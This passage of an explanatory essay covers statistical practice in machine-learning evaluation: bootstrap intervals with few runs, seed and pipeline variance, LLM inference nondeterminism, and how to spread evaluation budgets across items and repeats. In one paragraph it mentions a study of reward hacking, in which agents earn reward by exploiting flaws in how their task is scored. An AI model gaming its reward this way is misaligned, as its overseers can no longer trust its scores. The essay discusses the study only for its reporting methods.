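*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* used the published runs on Procgen, a suite of 16 games, to check whether methods beat the predecessors they were claimed to improve on. There were ten runs per game. The probability of improvement was only 40–50% for UCB-DrAC over PLR and 50–70% for a number of other claims. The paper describes such improvements as only 50–70% likely, which could be misread as the probability that the new method is better on average. The figure is the chance that a run of the new method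 beats a run of the old one, and it can stay near 60% however strong the evidence of an average advantage. With normally distributed scores, a true advantage of half a standard deviation gives 64%, and 1,000 runs would not raise it.

### What a bootstrap can learn from three runs

The bootstrap resamples the observed runs as if they were the only possible results, and three runs on one task give it very few values to draw from. The Greek language model's three scores, 68.7, 76.2 and 76.4, give 3³ = 27 equally likely resamples. One resample is 68.7 three times and another is 76.4 three times. Each has probability 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end. The "95% interval" for the average therefore runs from the worst score to the best, 68.7 to 76.4, while the t-interval for the same data runs from about 63 to 85.

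If results scatter symmetrically around the true average, each run is equally likely to land above or below it. Three runs all land on the same side a quarter of the time, and the bootstrap interval then misses the true average, so its real coverage (the share of such intervals that contain the true value) is 75%. A resampled average can never fall outside the observed scores, so the same reasoning caps coverage at 87.5% with four runs and 93.75% with five.

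Pooling tasks removes only part of the error. The bootstrap measures spread around the sample's own average, which makes its variance too small by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* runs per task. With three runs per task, the interval is about 18% too narrow however many tasks there are. For a plain average over many tasks, coverage is about 89% with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the coverage of their intervals by drawing 10,000 small sets from the 200 runs of DER and counting how often the interval contained the 200-run value. Stratified intervals for the whole suite had good coverage with ten runs per game but too little with three. They judge five to ten runs per game enough for the suite as a whole. Single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games coverage was below 95% even with 30.

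More resampling does not make up for having few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports Atari intervals computed from three runs per game with 50,000 resamples. Using that many resamples removes the randomness of the resampling itself, but each game still contributes only three observations.

Intervals that are too narrow produce false discoveries when researchers use them as tests. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) puts bootstrap intervals around interquartile means and treats methods whose intervals do not overlap as "cleanly separated at the 5% significance level". That reading is unsafe with very few runs. Suppose a study compares two methods on one task with three runs each. A quarter of three runs rounds down to zero, so no runs are trimmed, the interquartile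 mean is just the mean, and each interval spans a method's worst and best run. The two intervals then fail to overlap only when every run of one method beats every run of the other. Identical methods produce that result in 2 of 20 orderings, so the real false-positive rate is 10%.

Paired designs have the same problem. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of how to train AI agents, resampled three training seeds and then the test items within each seed, and all three of its intervals excluded zero. If one method wins on all three seeds, every resample of the seeds favours it too, and two equal methods would produce such a sweep in a quarter of experiments. Resampling the items as well widens the interval and so lowers the false-positive rate, but not necessarily to 5%. The paper's appendix does warn that coverage with three seeds is only approximate.

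*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) is a better example for small studies. The researchers trained an image detector with four seeds and computed the interval from all 4⁴ = 256 possible resamples. They presented the interval as a description of how closely those four runs agreed and reported the four individual results alongside it.

Faster software can remove the constraint on the number of runs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning, with training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly afterwards, and they settled on ten. This pattern is expected because the half-width of a 95% t-interval is 9.0 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with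 twenty. That is a good reason to use more than three runs, but whether ten is enough depends on the size of the difference that matters.

### Small tests of language models

Bowyer and colleagues studied the same weakness in tests of language models, where each observation is a right or wrong answer. The usual error bar relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of their title), by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal curve. But many newer benchmarks are small, such as the AIME mathematics competition, which has 15 questions.

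They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with known accuracies drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap interval also contained it too rarely. Two other methods stayed close to the stated level even on the smallest tests.

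A model that answers 20 of 20 questions correctly shows the difference. Its estimated standard error is zero, so the standard interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same answer, because every resample consists of correct answers. The *Wilson interval* instead keeps every true accuracy θ that would make the observed result unsurprising, using the standard error that θ itself implies. For a perfect score, that means every θ with

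1 − θ ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/20)

Squaring both sides and solving gives θ ≥ 1/(1 + 3.84/20) = 0.84, so the interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely gives almost the same range, 84% to 99.9%.

These remedies apply only to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each training run succeeded. For scores like 68.7 and 76.2, the t-interval is the safer choice with three or four runs, provided the scores are not badly skewed.

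### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Dropping the extremes makes an average steadier, but the user may care about the extremes. Suppose a method scores 0.8 when training works and 0 when it fails. If a quarter of the runs on a single task fail, the interquartile mean is 0.8, the same as if none did. If 30% fail, it is 0.72, while the ordinary mean is 0.56.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution. Others were skewed or had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed. The range within one standard deviation of the average excluded the failed runs. The interval for the interquartile mean covered an even smaller part of the scores because, like a standard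 error, it describes only the uncertainty about an average.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores. This measure works well with 100 runs but not with a few. The worst of five runs has only a 23% chance of falling below the true 5th percentile, so a small study usually makes an algorithm look more reliable than it is.

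The omission matters more in safety research. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a way to stop agents from earning reward by exploiting flaws in how their task was scored. The paper began with three seeds, later extended the comparison to nine, and reported the interquartile mean, which dropped the two best and two worst seeds and averaged the other five. If the repair had failed completely in two of the nine runs, this average would have been the same as if those two runs had scored slightly below the rest.

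When researchers pool scores over tasks, the lowest quarter tends to come from the hardest tasks. In the invented table, two of the three low scores dropped for method A come from Maze, so raising them to 0.3 would not change A's interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues were aware of this and suggested reporting other measures alongside the interquartile mean. One is the average of the worst quarter of runs, which is 0.13 for A and 0.20 for B. Another is the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall below a target score such as 1.0, which is 0.38 for A and 0.33 for B. The performance profile also includes every run.

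### How many runs it takes to name the best algorithm

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, doubt that a few runs can support a ranking of algorithms. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic small environments, about 334,000 times per combination, so they knew each algorithm's performance almost exactly. From these results they drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per combination, and computed bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's overall score. They used the mean so that the score would reflect bad runs.

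They then counted how often at least one interval missed its true value. The failure rate reached its 5% target only with 10 to 100 seeds, depending on how they weighted the environments, and they advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100. The weighting that needed only 10 seeds worked because its intervals were very wide. Even with 100 seeds, the intervals were 0.15 to 0.18 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Singling out the best algorithm, with no other interval overlapping its own, could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per combination. Adding environments helped, but leaving out weaker algorithms helped only if the leader had no close rival.

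This doesn't contradict the five to ten runs that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, because the two groups set different standards. Agarwal and colleagues wanted an interval that contains one algorithm's true score, while Jordan and colleagues wanted eight such intervals to all be correct at once and narrow enough to separate the best algorithm from the rest.

Their criterion is also stricter than necessary. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart, while a direct test of the difference needs 2.77, and that alone doubles the number of seeds. Their correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% error allowance by 8 × 14 = 112. Comparing the leader directly with each of its seven rivals, and correcting for only seven comparisons, would take roughly a third as many seeds, though still far more than ten for close rivals. Even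 in the Atari data, it took 100 runs per game to show a 10% improvement in the median.

### Testing how an algorithm behaves

Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely less on rankings and run more controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call *scientific testing*. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers they surveyed from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 131 compared performance on benchmarks and only 51 included scientific testing.

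Their example concerns exploration, or how an agent learns about parts of its world it has not yet visited. They compared a method that gives the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions with one that starts it in rarely visited places, using a small grid of four rooms. A benchmark would record only the score from the normal starting point. They also measured how far the agent's behaviour was from the best possible in every square of the grid, over 100 runs of each method. The agents that started in rarely visited places learned good behaviour over more of the grid, but none of the methods came close to the optimum everywhere. Unlike a ranking, this result gives a designer something to work on.

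For systems so expensive that a researcher can train only one, they suggest saving the system's state partway through training, changing one component, training briefly, and then returning to the saved state to try another change. This takes little compute and removes much of the noise, because every variant starts from the same point. But all the variants share one training history, so the result may hold only for that run.

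## Vary every source of randomness instead of fixing seeds

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends that each run redraw the initial weights, the data order, the random alterations of training examples (augmentation), and the split into training and test sets, and repeat the search for good hyperparameters. Anyone who later uses the method will meet a new combination of these, so a benchmark should estimate average performance over such combinations. Fixing everything except one component gives a clean comparison, but the result may hold only for the fixed conditions.

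### A model of the whole pipeline

They treat a benchmark score as the end of a chain of random steps:

1. The dataset is itself a random sample from all the data that someone could have collected.
2. A program splits it at random into training, validation and test examples.
3. A search procedure tries many *hyperparameters* (settings such as the learning rate, which training itself does not adjust) and keeps those with the best validation score. The search makes random choices of its own.
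4. The program trains a final model with the chosen settings, drawing new weights, a new data order and new augmentations.
5. The test examples give the score.

The target is the average score over repeats of the whole pipeline, and σ² is the variance of a single repeat's score. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the variance from each source of randomness on five tasks: classifying images, labelling the parts of images, two language tasks, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source in training, they ran the pipeline 200 times, changing only that source's seed each time. They studied hyperparameter search separately, running 20 independent searches with each of three methods.

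Data sampling caused the most variance in scores. Initial weights, data order and hyperparameter search caused similar amounts of variance to one another, usually less than half as much as data sampling. Many researchers at the time varied only the initial weights.

Two details limit this finding. In the classification tasks, the spread from data sampling matched what the size of the test set alone would predict. A model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points on 1,000 test examples and a third of that on 9,000, so a larger test set would have made this source of variation much smaller. The language tasks started from one pretrained model, BERT, and the seed determined only the initial weights of its last layer, so these tasks provide little evidence about initialisation in models trained from scratch.

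Later studies ranked the sources of randomness differently. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained models with 100 seeds each on three text tasks. Resampling the test set typically moved the F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, by about 0.015 or less. Changing the training seed gave a standard deviation above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Failed training may explain part of this. In the test-set results, one model had a recall of exactly 0.50 and a precision of 0.34, as it would if it gave every example the same label.

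Dufour and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness controlled by the seed affected their image generators. The standard deviation was 0.34 when they varied only the noise injected during training, 0.29 when they varied only the initial weights, and 0.22 when they varied only the data order. Varying all three together gave 0.44. Independent sources would have combined to √(0.34² + 0.29² + 0.22²) = 0.50, so adding up the separately measured variances would have overstated the total. In language models, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that a seed's success came from the combination of its initial weights and data order, and neither one predicted success in other combinations.

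The measured variation between seeds can also depend on the test data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports results for a speech recogniser trained with six different seeds. The six models' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on recordings from the collection used for training, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. New random splits of the first collection would probably not have revealed the larger differences.

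*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) accepts a fixed training set if everyone who uses the method will train on exactly the same examples. Otherwise, a new training set could reverse the ranking of two methods, because one may handle mislabelled examples better than the other.

### Why shared choices limit what repeats can do

It may seem that more randomness must make an estimate noisier. The variance of an average shows why it can do the reverse. Suppose an experimenter makes *k* runs, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ because they share some random choices. The variance of their sum contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the mean, which is the earlier correction for grouped observations written as two terms:

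variance of the mean = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of runs increases, but the second grows towards ρσ². Even an unlimited number of runs therefore gives an estimate only as precise as 1/ρ independent runs would.

The runs are correlated because they share some random choices. Each score is the true average, plus the effect of the shared choices, plus the effect of the choices drawn separately for each run. Repeats average out only the last part. Randomising another source in each run moves its variance from the shared part to the part that repeats can reduce, while the total variance of each score stays the same.

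In a hypothetical pipeline, the data split contributes a variance of 4, and data order, initial weights and hyperparameter search each contribute 1. The table shows what happens with 50 runs.

| What varies between runs | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error computed from it | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 1.0 | 0.14 | 2.45 |
| Everything except the search | 2.4 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
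| Everything | 2.6 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The design that varies the fewest sources of randomness looks the most precise but is the least accurate. The true standard errors are for a claim about the pipeline in general. Many published error bars correspond to the design in the first row.

The last row takes a lot of compute because it needs a new hyperparameter search for every run. Bouthillier and colleagues estimated that 100 such runs took 1,070 hours. Searching once and then making 100 runs with the chosen settings took 21 hours, 51 times less. They also compared the standard errors of the two designs. When only the initial weights varied, the 100 runs that shared one search were as precise as at most two ideal runs, each with its own search. When everything except the search varied, they were as precise as between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task.

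So the saving in compute is not always 51-fold. An ideal run takes 10.7 hours, so two of them also take about 21 hours. On the worst task, the 21-hour design only matches two ideal runs, while on the best it matches about 50 times as many. Varying only the initial weights never beat running the whole pipeline twice.

For paired comparisons, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same data split and seeds within each pair of runs, and drawing new ones for the next pair. A favorable split then helps both methods, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between their scores.

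### The probability of winning a single run

Their decision rule uses the probability of improvement, P(A > B), where A is the new method. The experimenter makes *k* pairs of runs, counts the share that A wins, and resamples the pairs to get a 95% bootstrap interval. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. The first condition guards against chance, and the second screens out improvements too small to matter. They chose 0.75 because it separated benchmark noise from typical published improvements on all five tasks.

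For the number of runs, they used a formula by the statistician Gottfried Noether. Allowing 5% false positives and 5% missed improvements gives

runs per method = ((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)))² ≈ 29

A threshold of 0.6 would take about 180 runs per method, and 0.55 more than 700.

Twenty-nine pairs of runs is somewhat too few for the rule as described. Noether's formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B, or 841 comparisons. The rule uses only the 29 matched pairs, and the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 when A wins at least 20 of them. A method that truly wins 75% of the time wins that many in about 83% of experiments, so the rule misses it in the other 17%.

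In simulations, the common practice of comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. The new rule, with 50 runs per method, gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. It worked almost as well with the design that needs less compute as with the ideal one.

The 75% threshold is harder to defend for small gains. If scores follow a normal distribution, winning 75% of single runs requires a lead of about 0.95 standard deviations. With the 4.4-point standard deviation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, that is 4.2 points. A real gain of 2 points would win only about 63% of unpaired runs, and with enough runs it would count as not meaningful. The same gain would pass easily in a less noisy pipeline. The rule suits a user who will train once and accept the result, but a laboratory that hopes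 to combine many small gains should care about the size of each gain.

When researchers cannot retrain a model, for example because they can access it only through a company's interface, they can vary only the test data.

### The case for fixed seeds

Fixing seeds is useful when a program crashes or a score drops, because an exact rerun shows whether a change in the code was responsible. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) calls this level of repeatability essential for debugging.

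Bouthillier and colleagues needed exactly repeatable runs so that they could vary one source of randomness while holding the others fixed. To check repeatability, they tested each source with five seeds and ran each seed five times. They also interrupted training after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and resumed it. These tests uncovered many bugs. Different GPUs and different versions of PyTorch gave different results even with the same seeds, and the image-labelling task never became exactly repeatable.

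Fixed seeds also help with controlled ablations, which remove or change one component to see what it does. The software in *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a study of how the order of training examples affects learning, gives every strategy the same initial weights. It also isolates the measurement code, because a measurement that used even one random number could otherwise shift all later draws and change the training.

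In the same study, five of six seeds for one ordering strategy learned within 700 epochs a rule that worked on new examples, while the sixth stalled at 20–25% accuracy. An experiment with only the sixth seed would have been perfectly repeatable but misleading about the strategy.

*Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) cites Drummond's distinction between replication, which repeats an experiment exactly, and reproducibility, which gets similar results from different experiments. A fixed seed provides only replication. Rerunning an experiment with its original seed checks the code and records, as it did for Reveron-Fonseca's agents, but it repeats the same random draws, so it cannot show how the method would perform with others. Researchers can also choose a seed that gives favourable results.

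An experiment can vary every source of randomness and still be reproducible. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), one master seed generates a separate seed for every model design, every run and every source of randomness within a run, so anyone with the master seed can rerun the whole experiment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for a record that others can trace, a measured variance, and conclusions that don't depend on one hidden seed, but it does not require every run to match bit for bit.

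### Why the same seed can give different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model picks the next token (a word or piece of a word). At zero it always takes the likeliest token, so the answer should never change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports asking a large model 1,000 times at this setting to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

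This happens partly because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits long sums into pieces and then adds the pieces.

The number of other people using a language model server can change the rounding in someone's answer. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits the sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding change can swap them, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from different text. Many people had assumed instead that the order of additions changed at random, depending on which part of the chip finished first. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was not the explanation for language models,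 since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often this can happen. At about 1% of positions, the two likeliest tokens were within about 10% of each other in probability, so a 1,000-token answer has around ten such near-ties. When they ran the same models on three types of GPU in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, between 31% and 100% of problems got different answers, depending on the model and test. They also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard instructions include the current date, so its prompts changed slightly when tests ran past midnight.

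Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16 precision, the standard deviation of a model's score across these combinations ranged from 1.7 to 9.2 points on a mathematics competition with 30 questions, and from 0.8 to 1.6 points on a test with 500 questions.

These figures are close to what fresh sampling would produce. With the attempt variance of 0.10 from earlier examples, drawing a new answer to every question gives the score a standard deviation of 5.8 points on 30 questions and 1.4 on 500. Changing the hardware therefore affects the score about as much as making another attempt. A single score at temperature zero is about as uncertain as a score from one sampled attempt per question, even though it looks exact.

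Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling many answers and reporting an error bar, or using a more precise number format at temperature zero. They found that averages over sampled answers differed between setups by 0.6 to 1.7 points, with 16 attempts at each of the 30 questions, and attributed most of this to limited precision. But random sampling alone would produce variation of about 1.4 points, so their results don't show that rounding adds much to an average over many sampled answers.

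### What identical answers cost

The simplest remedy is to calculate with more digits. FP32, a 32-bit format, nearly eliminated the variation in these tests, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduced that memory use by a third with LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Extra digits make swaps rarer but don't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues found that up to 0.5% of problems still got different answers on different GPUs under LayerCast. When they fixed the order of addition in the model's main matrix multiplications, only one problem diverged in all their tests, and the model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than with LayerCast.

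Another remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical. In a separate speed test, it raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. The slowdown varies widely with the workload. *CoRun* (2026) measured drops of up to 74% in token throughput. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed its whole batch by 56%, because all the requests had to use the slower method. The paper's system avoids this by generating text at full speed, checking it against a repeatable calculation, and going back if the two disagree.

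By November 2026, deterministic serving had become much faster. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept most of the fast calculation methods but stopped the batch from influencing which one the server uses. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models.

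Those built-in modes do not always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the exact numbers behind each next-token choice while changing the batch, how the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With one small model, three of four deterministic setups passed every comparison. With another, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. Researchers who need exact repetition have to test it on the model they use.

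In some kinds of training, numerical differences cause errors as well as variation. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses one program to generate answers and another to learn from them. If the two round numbers differently, the second program learns from answers to which its own copy of the model would have given slightly different probabilities. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but ran smoothly either with a standard statistical correction or when both programs produced identical numbers.

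Exact repetition matters much less for estimating an average over training runs. Dufour and colleagues trained 24 image generators with every seed fixed, so only rounding differed. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their size, but the standard deviation of the score was 0.047, compared with 0.44 when the seeds varied. Rounding thus accounted for about 1% of the variance.

Deterministic software also cannot show whether an answer is typical. The most common of the 80 Feynman answers appeared only 78 times in 1,000. A deterministic server would have returned the same answer every time, and researchers would not have seen the other 79. Running an AI agent once at temperature zero has the same problem.

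## Spread the budget over more tasks rather than more repeats

Asking a model one question 1,000 times, as Thinking Machines Lab did, shows very precisely how it answers that question. Most evaluators want to know how well a model does on a whole kind of question, such as competition mathematics or software repairs. For them, one answer to each of 1,000 questions is far more informative than 1,000 answers to one question. By this reasoning, someone with a fixed budget of attempts should try every available question once before repeating any.

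### One run on each of many problems

Researchers made the same argument about randomised search algorithms before large language models existed. These algorithms look for good solutions to hard problems, such as a short route through a list of cities, by trying partly random changes. Each list of cities is a *problem instance*, the counterpart of an item in a benchmark. Some instances are harder than others, and two runs on the same instance can end with different routes. In 2004 Mauro Birattari analysed how to divide N runs among instances to best estimate an algorithm's average performance on a whole class of problems. *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) summarises the answer as running the algorithm once on each of N different instances.

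They also give the variance behind this result. If instance *i* gets *nᵢ* runs and the estimate is the average of all N runs, then in the vocabulary of benchmarks its variance is

attempt variance / N + item variance × (n₁² + n₂² + …) / N²

The attempt term depends only on the total number of runs, while the item term depends on how the researcher spreads them across instances. With 500 runs, the sum of the squared run counts per instance is 500 if every run has its own instance, 2,500 if 100 instances get five runs each, and 250,000 if one instance gets them all.

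With the item variance of 0.15 and attempt variance of 0.10 from earlier examples, attempting 500 items once each gives a variance of 0.15/500 + 0.10/500 = 0.0005, or a standard error of 2.2 points. Using the same 500 attempts on 100 items, five per item, gives a variance of 0.15/100 + 0.10/500 = 0.0017, or a standard error of 4.1 points. At five attempts per item, a standard error of 2.2 points would take 340 items and 1,700 attempts.

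Birattari assumed an unlimited supply of instances, but benchmarks are finite. Liu and colleagues extended the result to a fixed number of instances from the class, where the best plan is to divide the runs among them as evenly as possible. The algorithm-tuning programs irace, ParamILS and SMAC already did this or something close to it. The proof covers only averages in which every run counts equally. When the runs don't divide evenly, averaging within each instance first can give a slightly more precise estimate. With 150 runs on 100 instances and the same two variances, it lowers the standard error from 4.8 to 4.7 points.

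The result also assumes that a new instance requires no more resources than another run on an old one, and that the researcher wants only the class average. Campelo and Wanner (2020), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, agree that instances matter more than repeats, although 30 or 50 runs per instance had become customary in their field. They treat the number of instances as the effective sample size, so 50 runs on each of 20 instances are 20 observations, and counting them as 1,000 is pseudoreplication. But they point out that Birattari considered only the precision of the average. One run per instance gives very little information about any particular instance. After one attempt at each of 100 problems, a model that always solves the same 60 can look the same as a model that solves every problem 60% of the time.

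### Test questions as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies similar reasoning to language models, treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unseen, unlimited population of similar questions and the benchmark score as an estimate of the model's average score over that population.

In one of the paper's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The item variance is then 1/12 and the attempt variance is 1/6, twice as large, which makes repeats unusually useful. Making two attempts at each question instead of one lowers the variance of the score by a third, making four lowers it by half, and even unlimited attempts cannot lower it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance and takes the same total number of attempts as trying each original question twice.

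Repeats can still help a lot when a test is small. Miller calculates that when two models are compared on the same 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from about 13 points to less than 8. With the same variances, 1,980 questions attempted once each would lower it to about 4.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions immediately, the evaluator can remove attempt variance without repeated runs by using the probability the model assigns to the right answer as the score. This does not work for models that reason through a problem before answering. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions comes from an example without attempt variance, in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. With one sampled answer per question and an attempt variance of 1/6 for each model,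 the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

Setting the temperature to zero removes attempt variance too, but it doesn't make the score more precise. On a true-or-false test, a question that the model gets right 70% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 30% question becomes one it always gets wrong. In the example with evenly spread chances, the item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which is exactly the total variance of one sampled attempt (1/12 + 1/6), and the evaluator can no longer reduce the total by averaging over repeats. The expected score can also shift. For example, it rises from 67% to 75% if the model's chances vary evenly from one-third to 1.

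### The benchmark itself or questions like it

An evaluator may care only about the particular questions in a benchmark, for example when checking whether an update has changed a model's score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to them.

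The standard error of benchmark accuracy does not include the item variance, because the questions are fixed, like Reveron-Fonseca's maps. With 500 questions, one attempt at each gives a standard error of √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, and five attempts at each give 0.6 points. The table compares the two targets, and its last row assumes that the evaluator picks 100 of the 500 questions at random.

| Design | Total attempts | Standard error for similar questions | Standard error for these 500 questions |
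|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, once each | 500 | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 500 questions, five times each | 2,500 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 questions, five times each | 500 | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |

Repeats therefore help estimate benchmark accuracy, but only after every question has had one attempt. Testing a fifth of the questions five times each is a poor plan for either target.

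For the design in the first row, the usual standard error is 2.2 points, which is right for estimating accuracy on similar questions but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Keller and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

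Calculating the narrower error bar requires a second attempt at some of the questions, because one attempt per question does not show how much of the variation comes from attempts. On a question that the model solves with probability *p*, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the attempt variance. With an average attempt variance of 0.10, the outcomes would differ on about 20% of questions.

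The balance between variance across questions and variance across repeated attempts at the same question differs even between tests of equal average difficulty. NIST describes two tasks on which AI models scored about 83% on average, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. According to a mixed model, which estimates both variances from all the data together, the AI models were more consistent across repeated attempts at each question on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator would therefore gain more from repeats on the logic task.

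The idea of generalised accuracy depends on treating benchmark questions as a random sample, which they rarely are. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, accept that curators choose questions from some broader range, but object that each question appears in only one hand-written phrasing rather than a sample of the many ways people might ask it. Quirks of phrasing that differ from question to question average out as the test grows, but a quirk that all the questions share, such as an unusual answer format, still affects the score however many questions the same curators add.

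### Choosing the number of attempts per item

New items sometimes cost much more than new attempts, for example when experts have to write them. Suppose each new item costs as much as *r* attempts, and the evaluator then makes K attempts at it. A budget of C attempts pays for C/(r + K) items, so the variance of the average score is

(item variance + attempt variance / K) × (r + K) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on K, which are item variance × K and attempt variance × r/K. Their product does not depend on K, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

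best K = √(r × attempt variance / item variance)

The table applies the formula to the variances of 0.15 and 0.10, rounding to the best whole number.

| Cost of a new item, in attempts | Best number of attempts per item | Standard error compared with one attempt per item at the same total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | same |
| 10 | 3 | 7% lower |
| 100 | 8 | 17% lower |
| 1,000 | 26 | 21% lower |

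With these variances, a second attempt is worthwhile only if a new item costs more than three attempts. However expensive new items are, repeats can lower the standard error by at most 23%, because they don't reduce the item variance. If a benchmark has more questions than the evaluator can afford to run, a new item costs nothing beyond the attempt itself, and one attempt per item is best. Evaluations can also share the cost of writing an item. If writing an item costs as much as 100 attempts but 50 models are tested on it, the cost is two attempts per model, so one attempt per item is again best.

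*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* directly tests this advice on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between items caused about 80% of the variance of the average score. At the same budget, making every call three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot. The plan used new items first and varied the wording of the instructions when they ran out. With large budgets, the plan had half the error of a design that used each item once with one fixed wording.

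Adding items helps less when much of the variance comes from another source. The same study examined AILuminate, a safety test in which language models judge whether other models' answers are acceptable. Differences between the judges accounted for about 44% of the variance of the average score, and adding items does not reduce that part. Using fewer items and more judges lowered the standard error by 9% with the same budget.

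### More attempts at the noisiest items

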